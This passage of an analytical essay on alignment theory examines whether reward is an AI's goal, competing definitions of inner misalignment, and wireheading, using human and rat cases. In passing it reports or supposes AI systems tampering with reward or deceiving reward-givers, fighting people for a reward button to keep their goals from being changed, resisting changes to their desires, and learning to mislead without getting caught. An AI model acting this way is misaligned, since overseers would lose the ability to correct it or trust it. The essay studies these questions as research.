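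His most important reason is that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may think about it from the first task onwards, and training can strengthen those thoughts. In 2022 he had argued that an agent would form its main goals early in training, before it had any idea of reward, so there would be no such thoughts to strengthen. His second reason is that models have also read that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may behave that way once they see themselves as clever AIs. The third is that giving models the priorities one wants has turned out to be easier than he expected. This presumably applies to reward too, since one could simply tell a model to pursue it.

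It seems to Turner that his old argument still applies to people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. In the blocking example, this order protected the teenager. Candy already predicted her reward, so she barely came to want the signal in her brain. A language model that thinks about reward from its first task has less of this protection.

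If language models turn out to have reward as a goal, we can't conclude that people do. However, children know what pleasure feels like long before they hear about neurons. If that feeling is close enough to the reward signal, children have an early concept of the signal, and the contrast with language models is weaker than Turner suggests.

He has also said what would prove him wrong. Somebody would have to publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning met three conditions:

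- When it has a clear choice, it picks more reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without more reward. It does this more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.
- It learned to do this from standard training, and nobody told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

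None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions. The late o3 model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but it did so to finish the task. Africa and Ting's models could earn the reward and still complete the task. Metoyer's agents changed their own signal, but they gave up reward as well as the task.

The third condition is stricter than Turner's original definition of a reward optimiser. A model that reliably sacrificed its tasks for a higher score but never tampered with the scoring would not refute Turner's prediction.

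A second prediction, more relevant to people, concerns whether reward optimisation, if it appears, comes from reinforcement learning or from the model's training text. One test would be to repeat the result with a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, including descriptions of reinforcement learning and reward hacking. Such a model would still start with far more knowledge than a baby, but like a baby, it would begin to learn from reward without prior exposure to the idea that agents like itself are supposed to want it.

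## What counts as inner misalignment under each answer

A programmer who rewards an agent for collecting coins knows which objective the agent has missed when it runs past a coin. Nobody wrote a reward function for the woman who refuses the surgeon's electrode, so we can't call her inner misaligned without first naming an objective that she fails to share. The signal, behaviour and detected-condition readings each give her reward circuit a different objective, and the no-objective reading gives it none.

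### Three definitions of the term

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as a match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, so a system that doesn't search through plans has no mesa-objective and can be neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned. A smoker who lights a cigarette without thinking may be in this position. The woman considering the surgeon's offer is comparing possible futures, so the definition fits her better. Evan Hubinger has since said that humans probably do count, though he doesn't think they are a central example.

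Collman's two-part test from the 2022 thread doesn't depend on how the learner works inside, but unlike the 2019 definition, it limits which objective we can choose. Anyone who proposes reward-circuit activation as the objective has to show that a human upbringing leads towards maximal activation, and Collman thought it doesn't.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses an even stricter definition. He counts a mismatch as inner misalignment only if the learner already shows it under its training conditions. On his view, our use of birth control is a failure to generalise, because our ancestors didn't have it. The woman also grew up without the electrode, so her refusal couldn't count as inner misalignment under this definition, whatever her circuit's objective is.

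Byrnes wrote his definition with brains in mind. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), he calls an agent inner aligned if its value function gives each plan a value that matches the reward the plan would bring. Outer alignment means the reward function matches the designer's intentions.

His definition allows degrees of misalignment. If someone's value function assigns 10 to going to a party that would bring a reward of −5, it is wrong by 15. The definition also covers plans she will never carry out, so she can be badly misaligned about using an electrode even if nobody has offered her one.

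### Verdicts in five cases

In the table, "aligned" means that what the person or rat pursues serves the objective that each reading gives the circuit.

| Case | Signal reading | Behaviour reading | Detected-condition reading | No-objective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who loves lollipops | Aligned so far | Aligned | Aligned when she needs the energy | No verdict |
| Someone who refuses an electrode | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | No verdict |
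| A compulsive drug user | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned | No verdict |
| Someone who drinks diet cola | Aligned so far | Aligned | Depends on the condition | No verdict |
| A salt-deprived rat that wants salt | Aligned so far | Aligned | Aligned | No verdict |

Under the signal reading, the refuser is misaligned and the drug user is aligned. Under the detected-condition reading, the reverse is true, and most people would probably find that more natural. This isn't a strong argument for the detected-condition reading, because "misaligned" is a technical term and needn't mean that anything is wrong with the person.

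A learner that is "aligned so far" may be what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in new situations. The lollipop lover and the electrode refuser can be the same woman. When the surgeon phones her, her wants stay the same, but she now has a choice in which lollipops and activation no longer go together. If activation is the base objective, she was pseudo-aligned all along, and so is anyone else who wants lollipops for their own sake.

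The detected-condition verdict in the table applies only to her refusal of the electrode, not to her whole character. She may refuse because the electrode would produce a false signal, or because she is afraid of surgery. In either case, refusing doesn't get any sugar into her body. A hunger striker who gave the surgeon the same answer but also refused a meal would be misaligned with her circuit on this reading.

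The drug user's case is harder. On the signal reading, whether he is aligned depends on how we add up reward over time. If the objective is undiscounted lifetime reward, a drug that ruins his health and friendships serves it badly. He does well only if reward in later years counts for much less. Cocaine also raises dopamine directly, without the sugar circuit firing, so someone who takes "activation of the circuit" literally would have to call him misaligned with his sugar circuit too.

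Many drug users also want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes describes a similar conflict in an AI that values obeying the law but doesn't value having that value, and so would have a motive to change itself. On the signal reading, the drug user's craving is aligned with his reward circuit and his wish to be free of it is misaligned. On the detected-condition reading the reverse is true, so judging the whole person as aligned or misaligned would hide this disagreement.

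Whether the diet cola drinker's taste for cola is inner misaligned depends on what her circuit evolved to detect. If it evolved to detect sweetness, it is responding correctly and her taste is inner aligned. Any fault would then lie between evolution and the circuit, making it an outer failure. If it evolved to detect energy that the body needs, its response to the cola is a false alarm and her taste is an inner failure. The choice between Neander's and Millikan's theories of what signals mean therefore decides whether any failure is outer or inner. But someone with diabetes may drink diet cola to avoid sugar, and it would be strange to complain that she is fooling her circuit when she does it to protect her body.

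The rat is the clearest success, because it wanted what its innate circuitry would reward. It also placed a high value on approaching a lever that delivered no salt that day, but that was a mistake about the lever, and the verdict in the table is about its desire for salt.

We can't always separate the two neatly. Byrnes points out that if Tessa punches him and he mistakes her for her identical twin, he'll become nervous around the twin. A false belief about what caused a reward or punishment can leave someone with a misplaced desire or fear long afterwards.

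Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats didn't favour the lever for sugar water until they had drunk some while thirsty. On the detected-condition reading, they were misaligned with their thirst circuitry until then, so even healthy animals can count as misaligned.

### Whether the readings make the term useless

On the behaviour reading, every case in the table that gets a verdict gets the same one, because if a circuit's objective is whatever behaviour results, no behaviour can fail to meet it. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about what they call a behavioural objective, the objective that a system appears to be pursuing. We can give one even to a brick or a bottle cap by scoring it 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The score is then always 1, so we learn nothing about the object from it.

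Collman could avoid this by defining the objective as what the circuit tends to produce under ordinary conditions, but he'd have to say how common a result must be to count as a tendency. Suppose it has to happen to most people. By the 2011 estimates, most nicotine users eventually become dependent, but most cocaine users don't. A dependent smoker would then be aligned with his reward circuits and a dependent cocaine user misaligned, although reward may have trained both habits in much the same way. To get a more sensible result, we'd need to explain what a circuit is supposed to do, which we can't learn by counting cases.

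The signal reading has the opposite problem, because it makes nearly every human value count as misaligned. A father who wants his daughter to be happy would choose her happiness over a stronger signal in his own brain. Many people who love music, justice or their friends would also choose those over the signal. Only someone who wanted activation itself, regardless of the consequences, would be robustly aligned. Turner accepts something close to this in a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which calls human values "inner alignment failures on the reward circuitry in the human brain".

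A claim that applies to almost everyone can still be informative, such as the claim that hardly anyone tries to maximise their genetic fitness. But the signal reading does little to distinguish one person from another, since the devoted father and the man who loves only money both fail in the same way. We could recover some differences by measuring how much reward each of them gives up, but we'd need weights for the different signals, and nobody has found those weights.

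Activation also has the advantage of fitting any history of rewards, as Byrnes notes of the value function "I like it when there's a ground-truth reward signal", but this does very little to support it as a candidate. Turner's lollipop argument relied on activation being present in every upbringing, but we have defined reward as activation, so no upbringing could have counted against it.

The detected-condition reading can become trivial too, if its defenders choose the condition after they've seen the behaviour. They could call the cola drinker aligned because the circuit detects sweetness, then call the child who stops eating when she is full aligned because the circuit detects a need for energy. To avoid this, they have to choose one condition for the circuit and accept the awkward cases that follow. If they choose a need for energy, for example, they have to accept that people are often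 misaligned when they eat pudding.

The no-objective reading yields no verdicts about inner misalignment, so it can't yield a false one. People who hold it can still say that a child doesn't want what her parents hoped she'd want, or that an AI doesn't want what its designers intended. But these statements compare the child's or the AI's goals with other people's, which requires no theory of reward circuits.

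### What Byrnes's definition implies about wireheading

An electrode in the woman's reward circuit would give her a very large reward. If she gives the plan to implant it a low value, her value function is inaccurate, so she is inner misaligned by Byrnes's definition. She is also inner misaligned on the signal reading. This can be true even if she predicts the signal correctly, because predicting it doesn't make her want it.

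Byrnes calls this difficulty a Catch-22. If an agent's value function becomes perfectly accurate, the agent will find a plan to seize its own reward signal extremely attractive and will carry it out. If the value function is less than perfectly accurate, the agent is inner misaligned by definition. Byrnes therefore accepts that an update in favour of wireheading increases inner alignment, but still calls it bad because the designer doesn't want it. He recommends judging each update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to the designer's intentions.

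I think he concedes more than he has to. He also describes inner alignment as a match between the value function and the reward circuit's source code, and the code may not match the signal once somebody has tampered with the signal. Suppose the code's rule is "send 10 when she is hungry and her taste buds signal sweetness", but the electrode would produce a signal of 100. If her learning rate is one half, a single press raises the value she assigns to pressing from 0 to 50.

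| Plan | Her value | Reward under the circuit's rule | Signal she would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipop when hungry | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Electrode, before the first press | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Electrode, after one press | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The press reduces her error from 100 to 50 if we measure it against the signal, which makes her better aligned, but raises it from 0 to 50 if we measure it against the rule, which makes her worse aligned. Byrnes's definition agrees with the signal reading only if we choose the signal as the standard. If we choose the rule, refusing the electrode is accurate, as the detected-condition reading would suggest.

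The rule mentions taste buds, though, so electrical stimulation of the tongue satisfies it as well as a lollipop does. A brain also has no written code, so we'd have to infer the rule from the circuit's responses and decide to exclude its response to the electrode. A defender of the signal reading will say that "fire when someone applies a current" is as much a part of how the circuit works as "fire when she tastes sugar". We'd need the circuit's evolutionary history, or some other account of its function, to justify excluding the current.

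Even if Byrnes's definition favours the signal, it doesn't imply that the circuit has a goal. The definition requires accurate predictions of reward, and we can judge their accuracy without assuming that anything in the brain is trying to maximise reward.

### Whether designers should want inner misalignment

Pope wanted designers to cause the right kind of inner misalignment, and Collman doubted that a second attempt would have the same result as the first. Turner has pointed out that the process repeats in every child, but those billions of children aren't independent trials, because they have similar reward circuits and bodies and nearly all of them grow up among other humans. An AI wouldn't have these things unless its designers supplied them. Even among people, the results vary a good deal. Byrnes remarked that lots of adults are trying to take care of their children and lots aren't,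 which he considered a poor basis for expecting the method to succeed with an AI.

Pope's advice also depends on what counts as failure. If the circuits' objective is their own activation, then a child who comes to love her friends has missed that objective, and a designer should study how missing it led to such a good result. If some of her circuits evolved to detect good company, her friendships are partly a success, and the designer should study what the circuits detect and try to write better ones. Both projects would involve watching how rewards shape children, but the designer would worry about different things when the AI's desires started to match its reward more closely.

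Turner's later essay gives a reason not to aim for a close match. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and trains an AI to care about a very clever person's estimate of how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training succeeds completely, the AI cares about high estimates, not diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the person, and the designer will have to make the person impossible to fool. Turner compares this to building a superintelligence that only cares about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it has to make diamonds to get toasters.

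He'd rather use rewards to build an interest in diamonds directly, even if the reward function poorly describes what he wants. This reconciles his seemingly conflicting claims that reward isn't a goal and that human values are inner alignment failures. He uses "inner alignment" literally, to mean caring only about the output of the reward function, and says that we shouldn't want it.

One reader of Byrnes's chapter disagrees and would rather write a very good reward function and align the AI to it as closely as possible. This reader thinks the risk of wireheading is low and fears that an inner misaligned AI would waste all the work that went into the reward function. This position is reasonable if designers can write such a function, but Byrnes and Turner both doubt that anyone knows how.

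An AI that refuses to wirehead isn't necessarily safe. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope remarks that an AI with its own goals would probably want to control its reward button to stop people from changing those goals. It might therefore fight people for control of the button even if it never wanted to press it.

### Too much learning or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes treats the choice as a question of how long learning should continue. As long as reward keeps updating an agent's desires, they tend to match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent may eventually learn to kidnap people's families to get that approval. Wireheading is an extreme case of the same problem.

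The obvious remedy is to stop the updates before the desires fit too well. People already do something like this. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". His value function for cigarettes may well be inaccurate, and he intends to leave it uncorrected. The woman who turns down the electrode because she foresees its effect on her is making the same choice.

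This is good for a designer if the AI is protecting good desires from experiences that would spoil them, but bad if it is avoiding experiences that would correct bad desires. Byrnes expects agents with plans for the distant future to resist most changes to their desires. For example, a man who has spent years on nuclear disarmament won't accept a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, because people welcome some changes, and many say they've grown older and wiser.

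If the updates stop too early, the agent's final desires may depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes considers this a minor danger compared with how its concepts may develop later. Suppose designers manage to make an AI want "human flourishing" and then freeze that desire. The AI will keep learning about the world, and new technologies will create situations that fit some parts of the concept and not others. A person in such a situation can keep checking how she feels about it, using the innate reactions that originally shaped the concept, but the AI may have nothing similar to consult.

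Stopping an agent's learning at the right moment may not be possible. Byrnes thinks an agent could discover loopholes before it learns what its designers meant. For example, it might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", because people visibly get annoyed when they catch it. He prefers methods that block some updates and allow others, but he has no complete plan for doing so.

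This leads him to describe the two kinds of failure differently. Goal misgeneralisation, his near-synonym for inner misalignment, occurs when an agent's desires don't update, and specification gaming occurs when they do update and become worse for the designer. He can therefore discuss both failures without deciding what the reward circuit's objective is, but only because an AI has a designer. For the woman with the electrode, we'd have to judge what counts as worse by evolution's standard or her own.

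### When reward depends on thoughts

The distinction between inner and outer alignment works best when reward depends only on what happens outside the agent's head. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", and they include almost every reward in the research literature, such as points for winning at chess. If a chess program plays badly, we can ask whether the programmer rewarded the wrong thing or whether the program misjudged what would bring reward. These questions are separate because thinking alone can't change whether the program has won.

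Some rewards in brains also seem to depend on thoughts. In Byrnes's account of fear, for example, the brain learns to predict what will cause a fear reaction, and the prediction can trigger the reaction. Someone with a phobia sees a harmless garden spider, predicts that she'll be terrified, and is terrified. Her prediction was accurate, so her value function is inner aligned by Byrnes's definition. Her innate circuitry may be the same as everyone else's. Something has gone wrong, but we can't assign the fault to the reward function or to what she has learned, because what she has learned helps determine the reward.

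Rewarding thoughts also creates a new way to cheat. In his 2020 post about the salt experiment, Byrnes first proposed that a rat short of salt gets a reward for imagining its taste. Such a rat could daydream about salt until it died. After readers objected to his description, he suggested that the reward depends on changes in how strongly the rat expects salt. If its expectation rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the rat gains 1 and then loses 1, so a daydream earns it nothing overall. This resembles the reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, with the strength of the expectation as the potential.

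Byrnes thinks human compassion works through thoughts too. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he agrees to let it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away for him ever to see or hear, and nobody would find out. He'd still refuse, because the thought of their suffering would bring him displeasure as real as the pain of a stubbed toe. An AI whose rewards depended only on what its trainers could observe would have no such displeasure to stop it.

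Byrnes's explanation is that innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch train a second, learned detector, but only while people are present. When nobody is there, the learned detector stops updating but still responds to thoughts. People therefore don't unlearn their compassion every time they get away with harming someone who isn't in the room. One reader objected that for most of history people tolerated slavery they saw firsthand, and argued that culture and deliberate reasoning contribute much more than Byrnes allows.

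If Byrnes is right, his refusal to harm the aliens is accurate by his own definition, because harming them would bring him negative reward. On the detected-condition reading, it may be a false alarm. The circuit presumably evolved to respond to people nearby, but these aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling. Most of us would be glad of the error, so a designer who copied the circuit might not want to correct it.

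Byrnes believes that a safe AI that learns as brains do will need rewards that depend on what it is thinking, though such rewards aren't sufficient for safety. Curiosity is one such reward, and he expects it to make an AI more dangerous. One of his suggestions is to have a monitoring system read an AI's thoughts and adjust its rewards accordingly. The designer would then influence the reward and the learned desires together, and so couldn't solve outer and inner alignment one after the other.

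Thought-dependent reward also complicates the verdict on the woman and the surgeon. Suppose that imagining herself at home with the button, no longer interested in her children, gives her a strong negative reward now, although pressing it would give her a large positive one later. The low value she gives the operation accurately predicts how her circuits respond when she thinks about it, but not how they would respond once she had the electrode. Under Byrnes's definition, she would be misaligned if we compare her value with the reward after the operation, but nothing in her circuits makes that reward more authoritative than the one she gets while deciding.
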